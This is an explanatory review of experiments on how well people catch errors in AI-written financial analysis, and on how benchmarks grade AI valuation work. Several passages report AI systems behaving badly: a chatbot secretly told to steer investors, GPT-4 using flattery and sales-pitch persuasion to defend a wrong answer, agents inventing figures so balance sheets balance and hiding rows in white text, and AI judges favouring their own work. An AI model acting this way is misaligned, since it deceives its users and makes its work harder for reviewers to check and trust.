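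Some participants then discussed the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which knew how much they were investing. The model was good at the problem: when the researchers asked it neutrally for the better provider, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, however, they instructed it to promote one provider, chosen at random, and didn't tell the investors. Other participants got advice from a person who would earn a commission if they chose a particular provider. Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose correctly. With advice, the share depended on which provider the adviser was promoting:

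| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, might gain from their choice. An expert's interests are one of Goldman's five sources of evidence about experts, but knowing about the bank's interest made no measurable difference here. Investors didn't know which choice would pay the bank, so they had reason to be suspicious but not of any particular recommendation. The professional advisers were somewhat less persuasive than the chatbots, but only 200 investors talked to one, and the gap was clearer for good advice than for bad.

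These figures also show how reliable the chatbot would have to be for its users to come out ahead. If it promotes the better provider in a share q of conversations, the percentage of investors who choose correctly is

34.4 + 52.8 × q

This passes 63.7, the figure without advice, when q is about 0.55. A chatbot that tried to find the better provider and succeeded 99% of the time would therefore help investors a great deal. But most investors follow the chatbot almost as readily when someone has told it to recommend the worse provider. Most sent it only one message before deciding.

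It is harder to tell from this experiment whether knowledge protects people. Among investors who contributed 67 units or more, for whom B was right, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues take this drop as a reason to doubt that financial literacy is enough. But among those who contributed less, for whom A was right, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, so most people in both groups picked B. The researchers raise the possibility that many simply chose the lower percentage fee. If so, the chatbot led the larger investors to abandon a rule of thumb that happened to suit them, and the drop is little evidence about people who had understood the fees.

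### Consultants with a wrong answer in front of them

Professionals who review AI work know more than these investors and have a reputation to protect. The best-known experiment on them, from 2023, tested GPT-4, then the strongest model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes how 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked on realistic consulting tasks. About half of them were given a business case in which they had to reconcile figures and interviews and recommend one of a fictional company's clothing brands for investment.

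Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% reached the right answer, in an average of 38 minutes. Of those with GPT-4, 71% did, in 31 minutes. Of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, 60% did, in 26 minutes. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, because each had only about 120 people, but both did clearly worse than the group without AI.

Graders also scored how coherent each recommendation was, separately from whether it was correct. The average coherence score rose from 5.9 without AI to 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Correctness fell in the same order, so a manager who judged the three groups by the quality of their write-ups would have ranked the least accurate group first.

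BCG looked for a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, an account by one of the researchers, says that finding one wasn't easy. The results therefore show what happens when a model is wrong, but not how often that happens, and a 2026 model might well solve the same case. They are somewhat encouraging for expert review, since seven in ten consultants who had GPT-4 alone still reached the right answer. But these consultants were writing their own recommendations, which isn't quite the same as checking a finished one.

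Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a follow-up study by Randazzo and colleagues of 72 of the consultants, who had tried to check GPT-4's answer by questioning it. At first GPT-4 gave more statistics to support its recommendation. When a consultant pressed further, it responded with an apology and praise for their input but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch.

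In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) puts the number of consultants in this research at 244, the same number that had GPT-4 for the clothing case. If these are the same people, only about three in ten questioned the model's answer in the conversation. Others may have checked it against the case documents without saying so.

Downes, commenting on the follow-up, objects that the model is out of date and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The first objection is fair, since newer models may respond differently when challenged. The second is less convincing, because 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the answer the case's designers intended. Their agreement doesn't prove the answer right, but it means people in the profession didn't find the case very open-ended.

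A model that handled criticism differently might not help the reviewer much either. If it changed its answer whenever someone objected, that would be no better evidence of whether the answer was right than GPT-4's persistence. A consultant has to check the figures to learn whether a recommendation is right, and the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest having a second AI system criticise the first one's output. That might work if the second system looks at the original documents, for the same reasons that a critic could help with the Calder note.

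DHInsights reports a medical experiment by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI system classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors taking part didn't notice that it was useless. Their results closely matched those of laypeople in an earlier study by the same team. The task was to spot a pattern in a series of outcomes, so medical training may not have helped much.

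### Too much trust and too little

The consultants had to work out the right answer themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who accepted GPT-4's error missed it or saw a problem and deferred to the model anyway. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates deference in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. They reviewed a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10, next to a list marking each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Depending on the version, either four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, or one was correct and the fair grade was 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the 5, and half that an AI system had.

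When the suggested grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no reliable difference.

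The label had a real effect, but it was small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The suggested grade was three points below the fair grade of 8. Even when it was labeled as a colleague's, the average teacher gave a grade almost halfway between the two, despite being able to see the marking. However, every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how many would have given 8 without one. Some may have disagreed with the marking scheme.

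Deference to the AI label seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says telling people that AI can be wrong isn't enough and they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. She also suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence.

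One result from Takayanagi and colleagues' study of GPT-4 looks similar. The students changed their predictions after half of GPT-4's negative analyses but only 12% of its positive ones. But this difference may simply reflect what the students predicted at first. A negative analysis can only change the mind of someone who expected the shares to rise, so if most students started out optimistic, negative analyses could change more predictions than positive ones could.

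Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors received good advice from specialists who had used AI. Auditors who felt their own AI skills were inadequate discounted the advice defensively, and the researchers tested whether a short self-affirmation exercise would help them judge it more objectively. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they already knew. A reader who counts two similar AI reviewers as two separate opinions makes the second of these errors.

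Tests of error detection should also measure how often people reject sound work, because someone who rejects everything will catch every mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written notes are flawed, and two reviewers each reject 16 of the flawed ones. The first also rejects 8 of the 80 sound notes, and the second rejects 56. They would get the same score on a test that contained only flawed notes, even though the second reviewer barely distinguishes flawed notes from sound ones. The consultants' case and the teachers' grades were always wrong, so neither experiment can distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. The fund experiment used both good and bad advice, so it could show that investors' trust hardly depended on which they were getting.

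### Accountants and analysts

There is less evidence on finding errors in finance. ICAEW, an accountancy body, asked several AI systems to plan the audit of a fictional company and had people who know auditing review the results. According to ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms*, the reports looked polished and some of the risk assessments were reasonable. But the reviewers noticed that one system had missed a warning sign that controls might be weak: the company had a new finance director and was losing many of its finance staff. The same system had also assumed that a long relationship with the auditor made the audit less risky.

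The reviewers noticed these omissions because they knew what a plan should consider, and a lay reader would probably have missed them. This is the clearest example here of domain expertise helping in the way people expect. But the test was informal, with no lay reviewers for comparison and no list of planted errors for checking what the professionals overlooked.

Working analysts may apply their expertise less carefully when they have more to read. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines what happened after the data provider FactSet introduced an AI platform for analysts. Forecasts by analysts with access became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. A machine-learning program's forecasts from the same information showed no significant fall in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the information was sound and that the problem was how the analysts processed it, possibly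 because the platform gave them more than they had time to absorb. Access to the platform was not random, so something else about these analysts may have changed at the same time. The study also measures forecasting, not the reviewing of other people's work.

The errors reviewers need to find have changed. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, sorts wrong answers by cause. For the weaker agents, 47% of faulty attempts came from building or delivering the spreadsheet badly, for example by booking a tax payment as money coming in. For the strongest agents, only 13% did, and 85% came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement. Checking formulas therefore catches a smaller share of the strongest agents' mistakes, and finding them more often takes a reader who understands the business.

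No published experiment appears to test directly whether finance professionals find such mistakes more often than other people. A direct test would need AI-written valuations, some sound and some with known flaws, such as a wrong earnings subtotal or a missing customer contract. Professionals, laypeople and laypeople with an AI critic would review them, and researchers would count the flaws each group caught and the sound valuations it rejected. The researchers would ask separately which valuations people preferred and where they expected the share price to go. If professionals caught 60% of the flaws and laypeople 40%, an experiment in which each person reviewed one flawed valuation would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

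## How far professionals agree on the answer

Before researchers can count the errors a reviewer catches in a valuation, they have to decide what the errors are. They can't simply use one professional's answer as the key for quantities that require judgement, such as the cost of capital, because professionals' figures often differ widely.

### One analyst marked against another

Tests of AI agents on valuation tasks often grade the agent's figures by how close they come to one expert's. Lu and colleagues checked how professionals would do under that rule. Their licensed collection of 1,001 valuation workbooks, built by practising analysts for deals and company coverage, included two or three independently built workbooks for each of 65 companies. They used one workbook as the answer key to grade another on the same company, then swapped the two. In 108 of these comparisons, the workbooks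 had at least three of the nine graded figures in common.

A figure passed if it was within 5% of the answer key for forecast revenue, half a percentage point for the cost of capital, or 10% for the value per share. The median score was 0.33, so a typical professional matched another on a third of the figures. Only 7% of comparisons scored at least 0.70. When the tolerances were four times as wide, a third of comparisons still scored below 0.70.

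| Figure | Within tolerance | Within three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | 27% | 67% |
| Long-run growth | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | 24% | 53% |
| Cost of capital | 13% | 56% |

The risk-free rate is the yield on a government bond, which anyone can look up. The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead, and beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. Analysts usually combine the three to estimate the return that shareholders require:

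required return = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement falls as a figure depends less on public information and more on judgement. The table broadly supports this, although the exact order partly reflects how much tolerance the researchers allowed for each figure. The cost of capital comes last partly because it combines disagreements about all its inputs. Two analysts of the same company typically differed by 0.32 on beta. If both put the equity risk premium at 5%, that difference alone changes the required return by 1.6 percentage points.

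The median gap in the cost of capital was 1.47 points, and one pair in ten differed by at least 3.74.

### What the gap does to a valuation

Suppose a business will produce cash of 100 next year, growing by 2% a year for ever. An analyst who discounts it at 8% gets

100 / (0.08 − 0.02) = 1,667

A second analyst agrees about the cash and the growth, but uses a discount rate higher by the median gap:

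100 / (0.0947 − 0.02) = 1,339

The second value is a fifth lower. If the market values the business at 1,500, one analyst will call it cheap and the other expensive. If the second analyst's rate had instead been below the first's by the same amount, at 6.53%, the value would have been 2,208, about a third higher than the first. Both examples use the median difference between professionals, so half the pairs differed by more.

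Debt widens the percentage gap for shareholders. If the business owes 400, the first analyst values its shares at 1,267 and the second at 939, which is 26% less. The median gap in value per share between the professionals' workbooks was almost the same, at 25%, but that is partly coincidence, because those analysts also disagreed about the forecasts.

If a test used the first analyst's 1,667 as its reference answer and allowed 10% either way, it would accept discount rates from about 7.45% to 8.67%. The second analyst would fail despite forecasting the same cash flows.

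### Same data, same question

Some of the disagreement between the workbooks may have nothing to do with judgement. Two analysts may have valued a company on different dates or for different purposes, and some workbooks may be worse than others. Restricting the comparison to workbooks built from the same year's accounts left the median score at 0.33, and the two values per share were not within 10% of each other in any of the 14 comparisons. But 14 is a small number, and analysts can use the same accounts many months apart. A third of all pairs of workbooks disagreed even on the risk-free rate, probably because the analysts looked it up on different days or chose different bonds.

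*Nonstandard Errors*, which Menkveld and colleagues published in the Journal of Finance in 2024, removes most of these explanations. They gave 164 research teams the same record of 720 million trades in futures on a European share index, and the same six questions about how the market had changed over time. A nonstandard error measures how much estimates vary because researchers analyse the same data differently. This is separate from the variation that comes from having only a sample of data, which an ordinary standard error measures.

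One of the simpler questions was how clients' share of trading volume had changed. The median team found that it fell by 3.3% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 1.2 percentage points. A harder question was whether the market had become more efficient, since teams first had to decide how to measure efficiency. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 points. Seven decisions, such as whether to use daily or monthly figures and how to treat extreme values, allow 1,440 different analyses of that question.

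Teams whose work was easier to reproduce or more highly rated disagreed less, and rounds of peer review narrowed the spread. Reviewers may have caught mistakes, or teams may have moved towards common practice. The teams were measuring the past, so the study doesn't show how far analysts differ when they value a company. Still, its results make it hard to attribute all of the disagreement between the workbooks to differences in dates and purposes.

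### When AI systems agree with each other

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave the same task to AI agents running on GPT-5.2. On clients' share of volume, the agents gave almost the same answer every time, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 0.1 points. Their reported estimates were more tightly grouped than the human teams' on three of the six questions, about as spread out on two and more spread out on one. The researchers then recalculated every estimate using only the main decisions behind it, which removes smaller differences in the code. After this, the agents' estimates were more tightly grouped than the human teams' on all six questions.

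The agents agreed because they kept making the same decisions. For the efficiency question, they always fitted one type of trend model, which only 36% of the human teams chose. They never removed or capped extreme values, though about a third of the teams did. Five similar valuations from one model may therefore rest on a single set of assumptions.

The word "errors" in the title treats the human results as the standard. In a summary also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld admits this is debatable. The agents seem to have done better on one point. Some human teams averaged daily percentage changes and scaled them up to a year, which pushes the result downwards. In the recalculated estimates, the lowest human results are falls of more than 100,000% a year. The agents avoided this method, so part of the difference between their results and the human ones was an improvement.

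Eight teams were in the top quarter for researcher quality, reproducibility and peer ratings, and their median answers were close to those of the full group. Weak human teams therefore don't explain the gap between agents and people either.

### Two professors and one company

In court cases, two experts value the same company on the same date for the same purpose and have to defend their answers, but each is working for a client. *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (2016), a decision by Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned the 2013 buyout of the computer maker by its founder, Michael Dell, and the investment firm Silver Lake. Some shareholders thought the price was too low and asked the court to decide what the shares had been worth. The buyers had first agreed to pay $13.65 a share and later added 23 cents.

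The shareholders and the company each hired a distinguished finance scholar, and both scholars used a discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis. Bradford Cornell, for the shareholders, valued a share at $28.61, while Glenn Hubbard, for the company, valued it at $12.68. The gap was about $28 billion for the whole company, and the judge called such gaps a recurring problem.

Most of the gap between the two experts' valuations came from their cash forecasts. Both considered one forecast reliable, a cautious one by the consulting firm BCG that assumed Dell would achieve a quarter of its planned cost savings. Hubbard lowered its projected computer sales to reflect newer industry data, while Cornell combined it with two more optimistic forecasts. The judge accepted Hubbard's changes, along with an adjusted version of one of the optimistic forecasts. The judge rejected the other, which assumed three-quarters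 of the savings, partly because it implied profit margins that neither Dell nor its main competitors had ever achieved. An intelligent outsider could make that check once someone had pointed out the margins.

The judge also rejected $28.61 on grounds that needed no valuation. If Dell had been worth more than double the price, a competitor such as HP would have seen a bargain and made a bid. This reasoning couldn't rule out a smaller underpayment, because the only other bidders were financial investors limited by how much they could borrow. The judge settled on $17.62 a share.

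The Dell case is weak evidence of how far neutral professionals disagree. The court's opinion cites a review of similar cases in which the median valuation by companies' experts was 16% below the deal price, while the median by shareholders' experts was 78% above it. If experts had no tendency to favour their clients, the two medians should be about the same. The case does show how far someone who wants a particular answer can move a DCF valuation.

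In 2017 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the award. According to vLex's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dell Appraisal Award*, the court considered the price in an efficient market generally more reliable than "the view of a single analyst", especially an expert witness working for a wealthy client. Potter Anderson's *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Glob. Event Driven Master Fund Ltd* (2017) reports that the court also warned judges against building their own DCFs to bridge "enormous valuation chasms" between experts. An evaluator of equity research usually can't fall back on the market price as a court can, because a buy rating implies that the market price is wrong. Using that price as the answer key would mark every buy rating as a mistake.

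### Replacing the answer key with a range

Lu and colleagues propose checking mechanical quantities exactly and comparing those that depend on judgement with the range professionals actually use. Their benchmark, GAUGE, gives an AI agent three years of a company's accounts and asks for a full valuation workbook, an investment memo and a list of assumptions with their sources. Of the 56 criteria, a program checks 29, an AI judge scores 23, and numerical rules settle four. Serious structural faults limit the total score. One workbook passed 96% of its criteria but could score no more than 40 out of 100 because its balance sheet didn't balance in any forecast year.

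GAUGE scores the cost of capital using two ranges. The first extends 3.74 points either side of the rate in a professional's workbook on the same company, because only one in ten pairs of analysts differed by more than that. The second covers the rates in workbooks on companies in the same industry, excluding the highest and lowest tenths. A rate inside both ranges gets full marks, and one slightly outside gets partial credit.

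Suppose the professional used 9% and the industry range runs from 7% to 11%. The first range, from 5.26% to 12.74%, is wider, so the industry range sets the limits. Discount rates of 7% and 11% would both get full marks, but with next year's cash at 100 and growth at 2%, they give values of 2,000 and 1,111.

To test the industry ranges, the researchers left out one company at a time and checked whether the rates its analysts had used fell within the range from the remaining companies. About 82% did. They then moved each of these rates up and down by 2.94 percentage points, twice the median disagreement, and only 58% of the altered rates fell outside the ranges. Some of those that stayed inside were probably reasonable, because lowering an unusually high rate brings it closer to the average. Even so, raising the rate from 8% to 10.94% in the example above would cut the value by a third.

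Narrower ranges catch more bad figures but also reject more good ones. Across six assumptions, including the cost of capital, GAUGE's ranges accepted 81% of the professionals' real figures and rejected 66% of those altered by twice the usual disagreement. The narrowest ranges tested rejected 90% of the altered figures but accepted only 56% of the real ones.

With a range like this, someone who knows no finance could see that a cost of capital of 20% is far outside normal practice and ask for an explanation. The range is much less help in choosing between 8% and 10%, a difference that can be enough to change the recommendation.

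GAUGE still relies on a single analyst's work for some criteria. To get full marks for its forecast profit margin, an agent must come within 1.5 percentage points, or 8%, of one professional's hidden forecast. Its ratios of value to earnings must be within 20% of those in one professional's workbook, although the median gap between two professionals' values per share was 25%. Many competent analysts would probably lose marks on these criteria too.

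### The trial on 55 people

If GAUGE measures skill at valuation, more experienced people should score higher. Lu and colleagues gave 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students three tasks each, along with the same information the AI agents had. Attempts that produced no workbook scored zero.

| Group | Score | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgement criteria passed | Workbooks with a serious structural fault |
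|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% |
| Students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% |
| Best AI agent | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% |

The groups' scores hardly overlapped. The lowest-scoring senior averaged 83.8, and the highest-scoring junior 76.6. Seniors did nearly as well on judgement as on mechanics, while juniors did much worse on judgement, so the judgement criteria aren't simply harder for everyone. All 24 AI agents did better on mechanics than on judgement, by a median of 26 points. Claude Fable 5 was the highest-scoring agent in July 2026, but every senior, 15 of the 18 juniors and six of the students scored higher.

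Something is wrong with that comparison, though, because the agent did better than the juniors in every column of the table except the score. In principle, the juniors could have made up the difference with excellent work, which earns 100 points where a pass earns 60. But the 29 criteria that a program checks, more than half of the total, have no excellent mark and can't earn more than 60.

The seniors' average of 88.3 seems too high to be possible under these published rules. A serious structural fault limits a workbook's score to 60, and 17% of the seniors' workbooks had one, so the rest would have needed to average about 94. Each total is the average of five groups of criteria, and the communication group can't exceed 73.3 because five of its eight criteria have no excellent mark. The other four groups would then have to average about 99, even though half of their criteria also stop at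 60. The researchers may have used a different scale, or the paper may contain a mistake.

The order of the three human groups is probably sound, because they rank the same way by pass rate. The best agent's place is less clear. It ranks between the students and the juniors by score, but between the juniors and the seniors by pass rate. The agents also had only 30 minutes per task, while people typically took more than three hours, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning for most of the agents.

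The trial has a more basic limitation as a guide to choosing an evaluator, because it measured how well people build valuations. Seniors who build better valuations probably know more about what can go wrong, but nobody in the trial reviewed anyone else's work. Adding known flaws to the workbooks would make them suitable for testing reviewers directly.

### Agreement on criteria

Professionals agree much more often when they judge a workbook against written criteria than when they choose a discount rate. Three experts independently scored 460 cases from the part of GAUGE that an AI judge scores, and they agreed with each other 89.4% of the time. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched their consensus in 86.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.85 among the experts.

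The criteria cover narrower questions than a valuation does. One is whether the workbook tests what happens when something in the business changes, such as sales volumes or prices. Two analysts can agree that it doesn't while disagreeing about what the company is worth. The judge's agreement with the experts was 82.9% on the valuation criteria and 91.2% on those closest to mechanical checks. Lu and colleagues received only summary figures from this audit, so they couldn't examine the cases where the judge and the experts differed.

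They also had a second AI judge, GPT-5.6-sol, score 96 of the workbooks. It gave the same score as the first judge on 73.5% of the criteria and was stricter overall. The first judge might have biased the results because Anthropic made both it and the two highest-scoring agents. But the second judge's scores were lower by about the same amount for Anthropic's agents (5.2 points) as for the other agents as a group (4.8), and it also ranked Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of the model from the second judge's developer.

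The AI judge has far more influence on GAUGE's ranking of agents than the professional ranges do. Removing the four criteria based on numerical rules, which include the ranges, hardly changed the ranking (its rank correlation with the original was 0.965), while removing the judge's 23 criteria changed it considerably (0.683). The quality of the ranking therefore depends mainly on whether the written criteria describe good analysis and whether the judge applies them correctly.

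### Rewarding the usual answer

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a figure's being within the range shows only that professionals use it, not that it is correct. An agent can learn the usual figures without learning when they apply. When the researchers gave agents tables of typical assumptions for each industry, the agents' scores for valuation judgement rose by 4.0 points. Training a model on 146 of the better attempts raised its valuation score by 8.4 points but lowered its score for assumptions by 4.9. Its overall score didn't improve.

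The agents' discount rates also look like rough guesses. About 40% were exact multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. Yet when ranking companies by cost of capital, the agents agreed with professionals about as closely as professionals agreed with each other. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.42 between agents' and professionals' rankings, and 0.38 between two professionals' rankings. A correlation of 0.38 is weak, so professionals often disagree even about which companies deserve a higher rate.

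The trial can't rule out that GAUGE partly measures familiarity with convention. The workbooks and the participants came through the same commercial network, so the seniors may have done well partly because they work the same way as the analysts whose figures set the standard. Shared habits would raise their scores whether or not those habits were good.

In the Calder example from earlier, an agent could lose marks for being right. Two-fifths of Calder's cash comes from a utility's programme that ends in 2028. Suppose the professional whose workbook serves as the reference missed this and forecast a steady profit margin. An agent that noticed the end date would probably forecast a lower margin, since Calder would have to cover its fixed costs from fewer sales. If the difference were large enough, GAUGE would give the agent no credit for its margin forecast and give full marks to an agent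 that had also missed the end date.

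## Grading by professionals, by checklist and by AI judge

Marking a valuation against one analyst's figures penalises reasonable disagreement. A test can avoid this by asking professionals which of two finished pieces of work is better, since they don't have to agree on a discount rate first. OpenAI took this approach in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well AI models do office work using tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, including finance.

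### Comparing two pieces of work

The test works as follows:

1. A professional turns a piece of real work into a task, made up of a request, any files needed and their own finished version. These professionals had 14 years' experience on average.
2. Other professionals review the task, five times on average, and the writer revises it until someone else in the occupation could do it from the material supplied.
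3. AI models do the task, which would take a professional about seven hours.
4. Another professional from the same occupation sees the request, the files and the competing versions without labels, and decides which is better or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour.
5. The researchers count how often the model's version wins or ties, and how often graders of the same work agree.

Graders can prefer the model's version to the professional's, so the professional's version isn't an answer key. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the 2025 test, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

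To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict 1 if the grader prefers the model's version, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two graders score 0 if they pick opposite winners and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The experts averaged 71%. Two graders who guessed, but gave each verdict as often as the experts did, would average at least 50%, so 71% is at best about 0.4 on the scale of Cohen's kappa. The 71% covers all 44 occupations together, so agreement in finance could be higher or lower.

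Graders also disagreed in a follow-up. The researchers took tasks on which a grader had preferred the human's version to GPT-5's and asked other professionals how bad GPT-5's work was. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought GPT-5's version was better. In about 29%, the grader called it bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was acceptable but not as good as the human's. Losing a comparison is therefore weak evidence that the work was unusable.

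A win is also weak evidence that the figures are right, because graders respond to presentation too. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions, mostly about checking the layout of its files, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The flaws these instructions removed included black squares in over half of its PDFs, which a grader could object to without knowing finance.

### Scoring against a checklist

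A rubric forces graders to look at particular parts of the work. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks that each require a complete financial model, such as a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation or a model of a debt-funded takeover. A finance professional designed the rubrics, which have up to 140 criteria and deduct more points for errors that would take longer to correct. Some errors end the grading at once. In the takeover rubric, for example, a model built on the wrong year's accounts scores zero.

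Professionals with two to five years' experience did ten of the tasks, and graders compared their work with that of two AI agents. The graders also decided whether someone could reasonably mend each model or would do better to start again:

| Work by | Average score | Models to rebuild | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 77.2% | 1 of 10 | 18.3 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 of 10 | 1.0 hours |
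| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 of 10 | 0.7 hours |

The professionals' lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 outscored them on three of the ten tasks, and if the two were equally good on average, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. Their lead over Opus 4.6 is much clearer. Newer models have since overtaken both agents.

A buyer can learn something from the number of rebuilds that the average score doesn't show. Opus 4.6 scored only nine points below GPT-5.4, but graders would have thrown away three times as many of its financial models. That ratio is very uncertain with ten tasks each, but a modest gap in points could hide a large gap in usefulness. A spreadsheet with a wrong tax rate needs one correction. If the agent typed in results where there should be formulas, the spreadsheet won't update when anyone changes an assumption, and a reviewer can't trace how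 the agent got those results.

Both agents made this second kind of error often. They also made balance sheets balance by inventing figures, which anyone who checked only that the two sides matched would miss. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, labelled in white text, to replicate a single built-in spreadsheet function. The professionals had the opposite weakness. Their models worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as a growth rate held constant without a reason. Lu and colleagues later found that AI agents did better on mechanics than on judgement, but their test included newer agents and used different criteria.

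A finance expert graded the professionals' models, and trained data annotators graded the agents', so this wasn't a blind comparison like GDPval's. If the annotators were stricter than the expert, the agents' scores would be too low.

The annotators had finance degrees and two or three years' experience with financial data, but little experience building models from scratch. Their scores nevertheless correlated at 0.965 with a lead expert's, which suggests that a detailed rubric lets people with moderate domain expertise grade much as a specialist would. This isn't conclusive, because an analyst guided the annotators and checked their scorecards. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a grader whose scores were all ten points higher than the expert's would still have a correlation of 1. Finally, the experiment included no graders without finance training.

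### Eleven per cent and seventy per cent

The results of a November 2026 test depended heavily on how graders added up the criteria. *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作* (yam News, 2026) reports that the evaluation company Handshake AI gave AI agents the work of a junior investment banker. The agents had to deal with more than 1,300 simulated emails, use ordinary office software and build financial models. Bankers usually need 15 to 30 hours for this work. The testers sometimes corrected an input late to see whether the agent would carry the change through.

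The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed only about 11% of the tasks. With partial credit, the top three models averaged about 70%.

Both figures can describe the same work. Suppose a task has six requirements and passes only if the agent meets all of them. An agent that meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others, gets 70% partial credit and passes

0.7⁶ = 12%

of its tasks. Work that takes a banker 15 hours probably has far more than six requirements. With 20, the same agent would pass fewer than one task in a thousand. If Handshake AI's pass mark was anything like this strict, a pass rate of 11% means the errors were bunched together, with some tasks almost entirely right and others much worse than 70%.

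Someone who doesn't know the work may misjudge both scores, probably taking 11% as a sign that the agents are useless and 70% as a respectable exam mark. yam News reports that most of the errors resembled small human slips, such as citing the wrong figure or forgetting to attach a file to an email. Such slips can be serious in a deal, depending on what they are and whether anybody notices them.

Two versions of the note on Calder Pumps could each meet nine requirements out of ten, so that both get 90% partial credit and both fail. One lacks its spreadsheet, which any reader would notice and ask for. The other doesn't mention that the water utility's programme ends in 2028, so it values a share at $20 instead of about $11.60, and only a reader who thinks to ask about Calder's customers would notice the omission. A buyer who can't read the work needs to know which kinds of error lost the marks,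 and neither a pass rate nor an average shows this.

### What it costs to have an expert check

Expert grading is slow, and so is expert review of work that someone intends to use. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if a professional lets a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the job themselves if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the job unaided

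Here w is the model's win rate, used as a proxy for the chance that its work is good enough. Across all occupations, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed less than five minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected total time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, which raises the expected total to about 464 minutes, longer than the professional would take without the model. Reviewing saves time only when more than about 28% of attempts are good enough.

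The estimate probably understates how useful the models are, because many attempts that lost to a human's work were still usable. It also leaves out the harm from errors the reviewer misses. Still, it shows why an AI judge is appealing. If a program could do the 109 minutes of reviewing, the expected time with GPT-5 would fall to about 250 minutes.

### Whether an AI judge can replace the expert

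The automated grader in *GDPval*, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Guessing could produce about 50% agreement, so the grader had roughly three-quarters of the experts' advantage over guessing. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

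In *FrontierFinance*, the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was too generous. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%, though these averages cover all 25 tasks and the human grades cover only ten. It gave its own work 84.0%, slightly more than it gave Opus 4.6, and *FrontierFinance* reports signs that it was biased towards itself.

The team also tested the same judge model on the same spreadsheets with two sets of instructions. One was a short guide to scoring from 0 to 100, written by someone with no expertise in finance. It listed sensible criteria, such as whether the data were accurate and the formulas worked. The other was the professional's rubric, which the judge worked through one category at a time. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human graders' was 0.20 with the short guide and 0.63 with the rubric. Some of the improvement may come from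 the rubric's length and structure rather than its financial content.

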